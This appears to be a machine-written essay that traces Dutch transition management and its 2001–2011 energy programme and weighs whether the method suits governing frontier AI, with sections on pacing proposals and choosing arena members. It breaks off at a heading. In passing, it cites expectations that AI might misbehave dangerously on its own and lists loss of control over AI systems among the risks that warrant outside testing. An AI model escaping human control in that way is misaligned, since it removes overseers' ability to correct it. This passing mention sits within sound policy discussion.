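# Transition management as a model for governing advanced AI

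## What transition management is and how the Netherlands adopted it

Transition management is a method for steering changes in society that take a generation or longer, such as a country's move away from fossil fuels. A small group works out a long-term direction. Others then try several ways of pursuing it in small, sheltered trials, and the people involved revise the direction as results come in. Dutch researchers and civil servants devised the method together in 2000, and the Dutch government applied it to the national energy supply from 2001 until the beginning of 2011.

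In transition management, a "transition" is the replacement of one system with another. Ending a country's need for coal plants would be a transition, because the companies, grids, laws and habits around its electricity supply would change too. Making the coal plants cleaner would only improve the existing system. The inventors of the method thought that environmental policy had put nearly all its effort into improving systems rather than replacing them.

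### Regime, niche and landscape

The method is based on a theory of how such replacements happen, which sorts the forces involved into three levels. One example is Germany's electricity supply, which the textbook chapter *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (2026) follows from 1986 to 2022.

The regime is the set of dominant companies, rules, technologies and habits in a sector, which reinforce one another. In Germany in the 1990s, that meant the big utilities, their coal and nuclear plants, and their comfortable relations with policymakers. Regimes resist change for both economic and political reasons. Owners have already spent their money on the plants, decades of small improvements have made the plants cheap and reliable, and customers have arranged their lives around the service. Existing regulations also favour the incumbents (the established companies and bodies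 that benefit from the regime), and the incumbents lobby to keep those regulations. The result is lock-in, a state in which changing course has become very costly.

A niche is a space where a new practice can develop, protected from the usual pressures of the regime. In the 1980s, German wind turbines and solar panels performed too badly and cost too much to survive on the open market. Public research programmes kept them going, and from 1990 a law required utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price. Many of the first people to put up turbines came from outside the industry, including farmers, anti-nuclear activists and citizens who wanted to prove a point. Hardly anyone in power expected much from renewables, and in 1994 Angela Merkel, then environment minister, thought they were unlikely ever to supply more than 4% of German electricity.

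The landscape consists of wider conditions that no participant controls. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 turned public opinion against nuclear power and led people to build some of those early turbines. The financial crisis of 2007–08 cut demand for electricity just as the utilities were finishing new fossil-fuel plants. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the government reinstated the nuclear phase-out it had recently cancelled.

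According to the theory, a transition needs developments at all three levels to line up. Renewables supplied 3.6% of German electricity in 1990, 6.6% in 2000, 15.9% in 2009 and 44.6% in 2022. The niche provided an alternative, and the shocks weakened the regime at moments when that alternative was ready to grow. The utilities were slow to switch, and in 2010 they produced only 6.5% of the country's renewable electricity. Transition researchers usually draw such a change as an S-shaped curve, with a long, slow start, a take-off, a fast middle and a levelling-off around a new regime. They recommend different policies for different stages. Early on, when nobody knows which alternative will win, they advise keeping many options open.

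Germany got there through legislation, elections and considerable luck (the 1990 law passed while the government was busy with reunification), and nobody managed the transition in the Dutch sense. Most historical transitions were also unmanaged, which is awkward for a method that promises deliberate steering. In *Transitioning policy*, their own account of how the method came about, Kemp and Rotmans (2009) report that their team drew on four historical transitions in 2000 and that only one of them, the Dutch switch from coal to natural gas, had been "managed".

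### The transition management cycle

The fullest statement of the method is Derk Loorbach's doctoral thesis, *Transition Management* (2007), which Rotmans supervised with Kemp as co-supervisor. The thesis arranges the work in a cycle of four groups of activities. *Explorative Transition Governance* (2026), a recent textbook chapter, keeps the same four groups and labels them strategic, tactical, operational and reflexive.

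The strategic work takes place in a transition arena, a group of ten to fifteen people chosen for their own ideas and standing rather than to represent their employers. They begin by restating the problem at the level of the whole system. For instance, they ask why the energy supply keeps producing emissions at all, rather than how to reduce the emissions of power stations. Then they describe the future they want. This vision is mostly qualitative and can contain several competing pictures of the future. Participants are supposed to change it as they learn, and Loorbach insists that it is not a blueprint.

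The next stage is tactical and turns the vision into an agenda. Participants start from the desired future and work backwards to the steps needed now, a technique known as backcasting. This produces a set of transition paths, which are possible routes to explore before anyone commits to them. Different people matter at this stage: heads of department, programme managers and entrepreneurs, who can bring their own organisations along and know which rules and budgets stand in the way.

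The operational work consists of transition experiments, small real-world trials with stated learning goals, each linked to a path. One Dutch example is a greenhouse that stores summer heat and uses it in winter. Dutch greenhouses burned about a fifth of the country's natural gas, so the trial mattered for national energy use.

The reflexive work is monitoring and evaluation. The participants ask what they have learned from the experiments, then adjust the paths, the vision and, if necessary, the membership of the group. This completes the cycle, although Loorbach warns against taking the cycle too literally. In practice, people do the four kinds of work in parallel or out of order, and emphasize different ones each time.

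Loorbach concedes that this process closely resembles the standard textbook model of policymaking, in which officials define a problem, choose a strategy, carry it out and evaluate it. It differs in two ways. The arena runs alongside the regular policy process, as what Loorbach calls a "shadow track", so that its members can think beyond current interests and the next budget. Evaluation also covers the goals themselves, as well as whether a policy has met them.

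Two approaches related to transition management come from the same research community. Strategic niche management focuses on helping particular innovations, usually technologies, develop while they are sheltered in their early years, whereas transition management starts from a direction for a whole system. Reflexive governance, which has its roots in political science and public administration, aims to get public institutions to re-examine their own principles and strategies.

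### How researchers and civil servants devised the method

In early 2000 a team at the Dutch environment ministry was drafting the country's fourth national environmental policy plan. The first, in 1989, had served as a model abroad, and under this and later plans the government negotiated step-by-step reductions with one industrial sector after another. Officials judged the progress real but too small to separate economic growth from environmental damage, according to *The transitions discourse in the ecological modernisation of the Netherlands* (Smith and Kern, 2007), an outside study based on 27 interviews. The team wanted a new idea for problems that seemed to persist despite every policy, especially climate change.

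Jan Rotmans, who had built computer models of climate change and led a research institute in Maastricht, gave the team a talk on transitions on 17 March 2000. Six weeks later the ministry invited him to bid for a study. He brought in René Kemp, an economist who worked on technological change. They had a budget of 83,000 euros and less than four months. Rotmans came up with the term "transition management" at one of the first meetings, though all the researchers present, including him, thought it promised too much.

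The project nearly failed. On 27 June the researchers presented their first ideas to a group of energy experts, and Wim Turkenburg, one of the most influential, dismissed the concept as fashionable and not new. The ministry's project officer became alarmed. Rotmans answered that the team would stop unless it could follow its own method, and the ministry, which had no alternative, let it continue. Early in July Peter Aubert, who represented the Ministry of Economic Affairs, openly questioned the researchers' scientific authority. The mood improved once the discussion turned to historical cases, and by 25 August only one of the officials involved remained critical. Turkenburg and Aubert later became leading advocates of the concept.

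Cees Moons, who led the work on the plan, then asked for a short list of principles. The researchers refused at first, because they feared that a list of dos and don'ts would make the method look like a planning manual. They gave way with ten principles, which the civil servants found too complicated, and finally with five:

- use long-term thinking as the basis for short-term policy;
- think across several policy domains, kinds of participant and levels;
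- treat learning as an aim of policy in its own right;
- pursue the replacement of systems alongside their improvement;
- keep options open.

The shortened list left out envisioning, intermediate goals, negotiation and network building, and replaced "exploring multiple transition paths" with the vaguer "keeping options open". The version that circulated in the ministries therefore emphasized patience and learning, but contained little about who decides the direction.

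In March 2001 the team proposed the idea to the environment minister, Jan Pronk. He would have preferred to build the plan around the ecological footprint, but Moons and others persuaded him. The plan appeared that year and named transitions in energy, mobility, agriculture and biodiversity. According to Smith and Kern, it committed the government to restructuring production and consumption by about 2030, and envisaged systems that would meet the country's needs with one-twentieth of the resources.

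Most of this account comes from Kemp and Rotmans, who describe themselves as advocates and warn that they may overstate their own part. They did interview officials to check their memories, though, and two outsiders, Smith and Kern, agree with their main point that the new policy language grew out of close contact between researchers and policymakers.

### Why the Ministry of Economic Affairs took it up

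The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which was responsible for business and energy policy, became the strongest supporter of transition management, even though most of its officials preferred liberalisation and markets to management. The ministry had never been quick to adopt environmental ideas, least of all from the rival environment ministry.

Among its reasons for adopting transition management, the ministry put the creation of a sustainable energy business first in a 2004 white paper, hoping that innovative companies would settle in the Netherlands. It also argued that a sustainable energy supply required long-term cooperation, and that government and business needed a more equal relationship. Aubert later added that transition management offered a possible remedy for what the Dutch called the innovation paradox, the country's habit of inventing things and then failing to bring them to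 market. He said the ministry's top officials required business to be visibly involved.

Loorbach also gives less flattering reasons for the adoption. The approach did not threaten existing policy, so each ministry could pursue its own agenda under the new heading, and sceptics found it hard to argue against innovation and learning. Smith and Kern go further and see the idea's strength in "its susceptibility to deconstruction and co-option", which let everyone find something to like in it. Kemp and Rotmans grant this "a kernel of truth" but point to the resistance they met, including a long battle inside Economic Affairs, where a handful of officials had to shelter the experiment in a small unit called Policy Renewal. The two accounts are largely compatible, because an idea can be loose enough to attract very different supporters and still meet stubborn opponents. That looseness would have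 helped Aubert's unit win the opponents over one by one.

By his own account, Aubert treated the talks with the researchers as negotiations over vocabulary, keeping the terms he thought would work and dropping whatever he found too theoretical. When the project was over, he told the researchers that "from now on we will deal with it ourselves". The ministry also dropped the word "management" and spoke of the "transition approach", because it wanted to be a facilitator. The energy programme therefore began with only the parts of an unfinished method that one ministry had chosen to use. Kern and Smith (2008), in *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability*, later warned of capture, meaning that the process could be bent towards the energy companies it was meant to change.

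### The Dutch energy programme, 2001 to 2011

In 2001, after a scenario study and talks with a small group of interested parties, the ministry chose four "main routes": new uses of natural gas, more efficient chains of production and use, biomass, and a sustainable Rijnmond, the industrial region around Rotterdam. The following year a senior official, Hugo Brouwer, took charge of a project to implement the approach.

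For each route the ministry then set up a transition platform, a public-private group, mostly from business and research, that chose paths and proposed experiments for its theme. More platforms followed for mobility in 2005 and for electricity and buildings in 2006. By the end there were seven, and Rijnmond was no longer among them. A support scheme paid for experiments only if they belonged to an official path, gave stakeholders an important role and had explicit learning goals. Between 2004 and 2007 the government spent 160 million euros on experiments through this scheme and a related one. Loorbach puts the ministry's whole transition budget at about 200,000 euros in 2000 and roughly 80 million in 2005, though part of the later figure was existing energy funding under a new name.

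The platforms look like transition arenas, and Kemp and Rotmans use the two terms interchangeably, as does Loorbach when he describes the programme. But in his evaluation, he judges that the ministry skipped the arena stage. Although it had a scenario study, it never gathered a small group of independent thinkers to rethink the energy system before the sector's companies discussed projects. He thinks the programme became a network of interested parties seeking consensus in fields where large companies were already innovating. His view deserves some weight because he was close to the method's inventors and had good reason to present the programme as a success, as he does elsewhere in the thesis.

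The Taskforce Energy Transition, created in 2005, was the first body with the task of defining a shared direction for the whole transition. Rein Willems, the head of Shell Netherlands, led its roughly fifteen senior members. In 2006 it combined the platforms' paths and experiments into a single action plan and asked the government to raise its yearly investment in sustainable energy from one to two billion euros. It had disbanded by 2007, and a permanent steering body replaced it in 2008.

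The other addition of 2005 was a joint directorate for the energy transition, created by the ministries of Economic Affairs, Environment, Transport, Agriculture, Finance and Foreign Affairs. The *Instellingsbesluit Interdepartementale programmadirectie Energietransitie* (2005), a decree of 9 December published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, gave it the job of naming themes, setting up platforms and proposing changes to government policy to help the transition. The directorate had its offices at Economic Affairs, and a board of six directors-general, chaired by the one from Environment, approved its yearly plan. In the explanatory note, the ministers praised the platforms for working "from outside to inside", with initiatives coming from the market instead of the government, and made clear that each ministry kept responsibility for its own field. The directorate could point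 out that a tax rule or a permit stood in the way of an experiment, but it could not change the rule. The decree was due to expire on 1 November 2010.

Brouwer was still presenting the programme abroad in that last year. In *Energy Transition*, slides for an April meeting in Paris, Brouwer (2010) summed it up as climate policy plus industrial policy, with a focus on "frontrunners" who would have to deliver 90% of future solutions.

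Soon after a change of government, the minister, M.J.M. Verhagen, abolished the steering body. He signed the decree, the Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (2011), on 20 January 2011, with effect from 1 January. Verhagen led the Ministry of Economic Affairs, Agriculture and Innovation, as the ministry was called under the first Rutte government of 2010 to 2012 (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2015). In his explanatory note he thanked the steering body for driving the transition forward. He wrote that his ministry had evaluated it together with the seven platforms, that a new energy policy was coming, and that the new arrangement had no role for the steering body. He did not say what would happen to the platforms. According to *Energy is too important to be left to politics*, an article in the electronics magazine Elektor, the governing parties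 had left the energy transition out of their coalition accord and had named energy, sustainable or not, as one of nine "top sectors" that were to receive the available subsidies.

The Dutch programme was designed to look as far ahead as 2050 but lasted about ten years, and the officials who ran it never tried the whole method. They ran platforms, paths and experiments for most of a decade without a proper arena, and the minister who closed the steering body did not have to argue against the long-term vision to do so. No government appears to have run a transition-management programme for AI. Anyone who proposes one has to ask which steps could work for the most capable AI systems. The Dutch experience suggests considering each step separately, because a government can adopt some and leave out the rest.

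## Whether governing AI is the kind of problem the method was built for

The inventors of transition management designed it for what they called persistent problems, such as climate change, traffic and farming. These problems have roots throughout society and no ready-made solutions, and partial remedies soon become part of the problem. *Assessing the Dutch Energy Transition Policy* (Kemp, Rotmans and Loorbach, 2007) lists six difficulties in steering them. People disagree about the goals, and nobody can foresee the long-term effects. Many bodies share control, so none can act alone, and politicians rarely look beyond the next election. It is hard to work out from a distant aim what to do this year, and the new solution can itself become locked in.

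Governing advanced AI involves all six, which makes the method look like a good candidate. But its remedies also need time to learn, newcomers too weak to survive alone, mistakes that people can undo, and an old system that most people want to leave. Dutch energy met these conditions fairly well. The most capable AI models meet them badly, although many everyday uses of AI meet them better.

### The six steering problems

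Kemp and colleagues found little dissent over goals among the ministries, companies, campaign groups and researchers working on sustainable energy. All of them thought the energy system had to change, so they could agree that the future system should be clean, affordable and secure, set a target of halving carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, and leave the choice of technologies open.

People who discuss AI use words of the same kind, such as "safe" and "beneficial", but have no agreed number. Scientists who want to hold back the frontier together are still working out what to measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to compress text in the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*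 (Kaplan, 2026), where he published his company's loss curve and warned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not account for the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

Energy and AI have most in common on the problem of uncertain effects. David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society has the most power over a technology while it is young, but "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (Collingridge, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the effects show, companies have invested in the technology and users depend on it. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, says the dilemma may be more apparent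 in AI than anywhere else.

Anthropic ran into both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become capable of helping to make biological weapons or of dangerous misbehaviour on its own. It did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them, so a law written then could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, and three American states passed such laws. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks were plain, wanted mandatory testing, and judged that governments' first moves were at least a year behind the technology. He is an interested party, since a company gains from light rules in its early years, but his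 reason for waiting in 2023 and his regret about lateness in 2026 fit Collingridge's description closely.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keep the rules flexible, or try to predict early which futures a technology might bring. Transition management does both, using revisions to stay flexible and visions to anticipate possible futures. Kemp and colleagues also adopt Collingridge's preference for solutions that need little capital and do not last long, so that society can easily change its mind. By that standard an AI model is a good choice, because its maker will replace it within months anyway, but data centres and the routines that organisations build around AI are bad ones.

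The Dutch programme offers little evidence that the method copes with uncertainty in practice. Kemp and colleagues concede that it explored the long-term effects of different energy systems only superficially and relied on an old scenario.

Control over AI is divided differently from control over the Dutch energy system. Dutch ministries, energy companies, towns and households each controlled part of the energy system, and transition management tried to coordinate their decisions by bringing some of them together around a shared vision. With AI, a few companies decide what the most capable models can do, while many schools, firms and offices decide how to use them. Most governments have no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) on their territory. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, gives Spain and Chile as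 examples of such countries, which may adopt AI widely without controlling the money or infrastructure behind it. The Dutch could ask the head of Shell Netherlands to lead their taskforce, but a Chilean platform for frontier models would have to invite foreign companies, which could decline and carry on as before.

Political short-sightedness did the Dutch programme less harm than one might expect, at least until 2010. By 2007 it had survived four changes of cabinet. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to its low profile, because for five years politicians were hardly interested in the subject and officials could get on with the work. AI policy does not have a low profile, and its timing problem is also different. Energy policy must survive many elections, whereas Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to pass a law, during which AI can change beyond recognition. The Dutch arrangements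 would help a government keep to a goal for decades, but they would do much less to help it act within a year.

Kemp and colleagues judge the choice of first steps to be perhaps the method's strongest side. Backcasting and small experiments connect a distant goal to this year's budget without a detailed plan. But backcasting needs a desired future to start from. Supporters of the early AI measures that Amodei lists (transparency laws, export controls on chips, data on what AI does to jobs) chose them without a shared picture of the future, because they would be useful in many futures. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that public policy should not depend on any single forecast of AI progress up to 2030. So the principle of keeping options open carries over to AI quite well, even without a shared vision.

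To avoid lock-in, Kemp and colleagues recommend a broad portfolio of options, regular withdrawal of support from the weaker ones, and some willingness to wait for something better. Herrera worries that governments will respond to AI too late to shape its course. In his account, AI becomes infrastructure once others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. A portfolio would help a school system or hospital group avoid depending on one supplier. Waiting is much harder for companies at the frontier, because a rival may not wait.

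### Whether there is time for several rounds of learning

Transition management improves its goals by trying things out, so it needs enough time to try several things in succession. Kemp and colleagues conclude from studies of past transitions that such a change takes at least a generation (25 years). The Dutch platforms took six years to choose 28 official paths, and the decisions about what to build on a large scale were still to come.

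In the autumn of 2026 Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), an article by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. At that rate it would release about 180 models in the time the Dutch needed to pick their paths. That figure exaggerates the pace of progress, because release counts partly reflect how a company packages its products. The fourth model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon before it, and its main advantages were a lower price and faster answers. Earlier in the year Google had released four of its cheap, quick Flash models in 106 days, while its flagship, due in June, was still unreleased in September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

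Changes in what models can do are a better measure. Amodei writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Dutch path selection alone took six years.

If one round of learning takes two years, from choosing a trial to running it, judging it and changing the plan, there is time for twelve rounds in twenty-five years but only two in four years. Fitting twelve rounds into four years would leave four months for each. That might be enough for a technical test on a model, but hardly enough to recruit participants, run a trial in a working organisation and get a ministry to act on the results.

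AI progress could slow. Amodei expects AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if progress continues for only another year or two, but his company sells the product he is describing. Still, a government that adopts a method with a 25-year horizon is assuming that forecasts like his are wrong, and the changes of the last four years make that a poor assumption.

The other possibility is to make time. Energy planners already have it, because power stations and grids last for decades, but in AI people have to create it by agreement or by law. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on risk prevention could keep up. The same month, a document from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify. At the end of November,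 Amodei set out principles for legislation and announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help to improve the next one, and that it has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

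These waits are short by the standards of transition management. Ninety days is less than the four-month round above and about one twenty-fourth of the time the Dutch spent choosing paths. It might allow one prepared test for each new model. Pachocki's proposal is closer in spirit to the Dutch method. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a stated milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, so when development continued would depend on how much people had learned, as it was supposed to in the Dutch cycle.

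### Whether newcomers need shelter

The method assumes that better practices begin with outsiders who would fail without protection, as Germany's first wind turbines would have. The companies building today's most radical AI are not in that position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash. He reports that Anthropic, then preparing to go public, claimed a potential market of $30 trillion.

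Niche and regime therefore partly coincide in AI. Google is an incumbent and also one of the main sources of new models. OpenAI better fits the older story of an outsider challenging incumbents, since ChatGPT's success drove the big technology companies to put far more resources into generative AI. But it did not stay a weak outsider for long. Transition researchers call incumbents that pursue radical alternatives themselves "regime-niches". *Explorative Transition Governance* lists them with activists and social entrepreneurs among the forces that can speed up a transition. In energy they are one source of change among many, but in frontier AI they produce most of the innovation.

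A government that copied the Dutch scheme and gave protected space to the most innovative companies would be helping some of the strongest companies in the world, with an obvious risk that they would bend the programme to their interests. University researchers, by contrast, can no longer afford to examine generative AI independently, according to *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024), and most of the expertise sits in companies with interests of their own. If any part of AI needs protected space, it is probably independent testing and research, along with publicly run alternatives to the commercial models.

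In schools and hospitals, AI companies are outsiders, but they have far more money than the institutions they are entering. German wind pioneers never had that advantage over the utilities.

### Whether people can undo mistakes

Small trials are useful because their failures do little damage. If a greenhouse doesn't store enough heat, its backers lose money and the next greenhouse is better. If town hall staff dislike their chatbot, they can go back to answering the phone themselves. Practitioners of transition management expect failures like these and learn from them.

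Some mistakes with frontier models cannot be undone. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. Nor can anyone reverse a successful attack with a biological weapon. Amodei wants outside testing for that risk and for three others: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that would speed up the other risks. He compares present models to aircraft, which need approval before they fly, and thinks later ones may be closer to nuclear material. A separate difficulty is that even a test of such a model might not stay contained.

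Kemp and colleagues read Collingridge as a warning against rapid new developments, and they recommend better knowledge of long-term effects alongside the capacity to react. For AI, following this advice would mean studying a dangerous capability before anyone releases it, and perhaps not developing it. The Dutch experience does not show how to do this, because no greenhouse or biogas project required it.

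### Whether there is an old system to replace

According to *Explorative Transition Governance*, transitions usually start from a stable regime that few people contest. The chapter pictures what follows as an X, in which one line rises as the new system builds up and the other falls as the old one breaks down. The Dutch wanted to speed up the rising line, hoping that clean energy would grow and fossil fuels would then decline.

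For the most capable AI models, governments face nearly the opposite task. The technology is growing quickly without their help, and those who worry about it want to slow it down or change its course. Transition management does include a way to do this, called phase-out, which is the deliberate winding down of a technology or practice. Frontier AI needs this part of the method most, but the Dutch energy programme never tried it. Kemp and colleagues noted in 2007 that the government had no plans to phase out unsustainable energy technologies and seemed to leave the change of regime to the market.

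Few researchers have applied transition theory to AI, and those who have did so for purposes other than governing it. CCSI's *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability Transitions*, a report from a Columbia University centre and Hitachi, examines how AI helps or endangers transitions in fields such as energy and industry. *From Niche to Regime* uses the three levels of niche, regime and landscape to study openness in education and science. It draws parallels with earlier campaigns for free teaching materials and open science, which show how hard it has been to turn open practices into lasting, system-wide change.

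Herrera comes closest to addressing this question. He treats AI as an emerging regime, a very broad one that spans finance, science, education, defence and other sectors. Investment funds infrastructure, which makes capable models possible. Those models may or may not raise productivity, which affects whether investors keep paying. Herrera warns that these parts can move at different speeds, for example when investment outruns its returns or capabilities outrun organisations' ability to use them. He therefore argues that governments should act on all the links early instead of adding rules after a product appears. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, as Herrera acknowledges, and does not test its claims on data. It is useful mainly because it shows that AI can be a regime as well as a challenger to one, but it contains none of transition management's arenas, paths or experiments.

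His view does suggest how someone might rescue the comparison. The old system could be the present way of developing AI, in which a few companies race each other, and the new one a slower and better supervised way. Some of the necessary agreement seems to exist. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September call to slow down. But they agreed on speed and could still disagree about where AI development should lead, whereas the Dutch agreed on the rough features of a future system. Karpf accepts that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the competing companies write the rules.

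### Adaptive rules and slower users

Defenders of a transition approach can point out that fixed rules have worked badly for AI as well. This is usually called the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Reuel and Undheim use the European Union's AI Act as their example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with obligations that depended on the risk category of each use. During the negotiations, companies began to build large general-purpose models that did not fit those categories, and the negotiators had to add a clause for them before the act's approval in March 2024. Reuel and Undheim argue that the act might have been largely useless against these models if they had arrived after it became law.

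The clause also risks going out of date. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Reuel and Undheim objected in 2024 that better algorithms could produce the same abilities with less computation, and that companies could train models to just under the line. The act lets the Commission change the figure, so the rule is less rigid than they suggest, but they were right about the algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, by Kaplan's account, and some of these were at the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for most proposed treaties that depend on monitoring computing power. A rule about what models can do might last longer. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews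 a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who would also aim regulation at capabilities rather than techniques, because techniques have both good and bad uses or do not match identifiable harms.

Reuel and Undheim's alternative is adaptive governance, in which the rules and the technology develop together. They took the idea from environmental policy, which also produced transition management. Governments would set binding minimum standards based on what they know now, involve more participants, monitor the results and revise the standards often. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge weaknesses, including thin oversight, uncertainty for companies and regulatory capture. Their claim that adaptive governance is faster almost by definition is less convincing. They cite the response to Covid-19 as a success, but governments were then responding to an emergency that everyone could see.

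The argument for adaptive rules supports only one part of the Dutch method, the reflexive step, in which participants check results and change course. A regulator can revise a standard every six months without a vision for 2050, a selected group of free thinkers or protected experiments.

The slower uses of AI give a stronger reason to consider the other steps. A new model can appear within weeks, but the organisations that use it change at the pace of staff training, budgets, professional rules and record systems. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* stresses that public bodies have to redesign their work, share data and settle who is accountable before AI does them much good. In medicine, Amodei, arguing for faster approval, says a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the American and European approval process, slightly longer than the Dutch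 spent on their 28 paths.

Most of the method's conditions hold better in places such as schools, clinics and benefit offices. These have established systems with habits and interests behind them, and they can usually stop a small trial without lasting harm. There is also time for more than one round. Agreement on the goal is less certain, since people who want better schools may disagree about whether AI should teach in them. Scaling up is another weakness. Kemp and colleagues found that the Dutch programme had not addressed at all how a successful experiment would change the wider system.

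Frontier development still affects these slower places, however. A school that begins a two-year trial with one model may end it with another, since the supplier can change or retire the original at any time. An education ministry could decide how fast its schools adopt AI and what they want from it, but it would have little say over how quickly the models change. That would depend on the frontier developers and the governments that regulate them.

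## Choosing who takes part in a transition arena

An education ministry that wanted to use transition management for AI in its schools would first have to choose who joins the transition arena. The arena sets the direction for the steps that follow, so its membership matters more than that of any later group. Loorbach's thesis sets out how to choose members. *An experiential guide for Transition Arenas* (Notermans, von Wirth and Loorbach, 2022) adds advice from ten arenas that the Dutch Research Institute for Transitions (DRIFT) had run since 2007, on subjects ranging from long-term care and inland shipping to the problems of single neighbourhoods in Rotterdam and Tilburg. The advice comes from interviews with DRIFT's own researchers, so it is good evidence of how arenas run but weaker evidence of whether they work.

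### The team and the system analysis

A transition team of about five people prepares and runs the arena. Some come from the organisation that has the problem, which often pays for the project. The others are researchers who know the method and specialists in the subject. Leaving out the organisation with the problem is risky. In an arena on long-term care, the Dutch health ministry was not closely enough involved and did not adopt the results, though some of the findings reached it later through other participants. But in Carnisse, a Rotterdam neighbourhood, the organisers deliberately kept the city council out of the team because constant staff changes had opened a gap between the council and the residents.

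Experts then carry out a system analysis. In Loorbach's version, they list the system's main components, such as its population, infrastructure and environmental quality, and work out how these affect one another. They also describe the system's history and the outside trends acting on it, list small initiatives that already do things differently, and map the people and networks with influence. Loorbach admits that no standard method exists for this. The analysis is useful mostly because a dozen people from different backgrounds need a common picture before they can argue productively. He reports that participants tend to resist it, saying they already know the problem and want to talk about solutions, and that sponsors also press for action.

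The team also has to decide what the problem is, and Notermans and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific way to do this. Dutch universities funded an arena on digitalisation in 2021, and its team started from lasting problems in higher education, such as the gap between people with more and less schooling, rather than from the technology. It then asked whether digital tools were making those problems better or worse. An education ministry could treat AI in the same way.

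The problem also has to fit the territory the arena covers. The province of South Holland commissioned an arena on inland shipping, but the industry is national or international, so few suitable people worked at provincial level and the arena lacked expertise. A country without a frontier developer would have the same trouble with an arena on frontier models, though probably not with one on AI in its own hospitals.

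### Selecting individuals

Loorbach suggests starting with a fairly large group of people who promote change in the system or have influence over it. The team invites them all to an opening meeting, sees who is willing and able to commit, and picks ten to fifteen. He expects about five of these to be the real "frontrunners", people already challenging the routines of their field, and thinks five are enough to lay the foundations. The group should draw on government, business, research, campaign groups and intermediaries, and should combine outsiders with some innovative people from the regime.

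The selection criteria concern personal qualities. Members need to think about a whole system in abstract terms, look beyond their own discipline, and have enough standing in their networks to spread the group's ideas there. They should not arrive with a solution in mind. Loorbach's list for this stage also includes "guts". At the tactical stage, when the arena grows to between 50 and 100 people, he looks instead for negotiating skill, analytical ability and specialist knowledge. He wants the team to put its criteria in writing.

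Notermans and colleagues test for these qualities in interviews, ideally an hour long, in person and with two team members present. One quality they look for is independence, meaning that someone can speak for themselves without repeating their employer's position, so a manager at an oil company could pass. The guide has no rule about financial interests. This would be a serious gap for AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for or own shares in the companies that build them.

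The interviewers also exclude people who think the system basically works and doesn't need fundamental change. This made little difference in Dutch energy, since nearly everyone involved already wanted a different system. In AI, it could determine the arena's outcome in advance. A team that thought AI was advancing too fast and a team that thought hospitals were adopting it too slowly could both follow the guide faithfully and choose almost entirely different people.

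Some people hear about an arena and invite themselves. Notermans and colleagues recommend interviewing them and briefing them about two-thirds of the way through, but keeping them out of the sessions.

### The sessions and what they produce

Ten to twenty people usually take part, and the same group stays together throughout. They meet four to six times, one or two months apart. They spend one or two sessions on the problem, one or two on the desired future, and one or two on paths and actions, then present their results at a public event. With preparation and follow-up, the process takes nine to eighteen months.

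A session lasts three to five hours, typically from late afternoon into the evening, and includes dinner. At the first meeting of an arena on hydrogen for the Port of Rotterdam, DRIFT briefly presented its analysis, and the participants spent two hours introducing themselves and responding to it. They then ate together for an hour and spent another hour drawing conclusions. Two facilitators share the work, with one provoking the group while the other keeps time and eases tensions. The discussions stay private while they are under way so that members can safely question their own organisations.

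The main product is a transition agenda, which sets out the group's definition of the problem, its vision, the paths, the first ideas for experiments, and who is responsible for what. Loorbach estimates that the first cycle, from the experts' preparation to the first experiments, takes two to four years.

### A few innovators or a representative body

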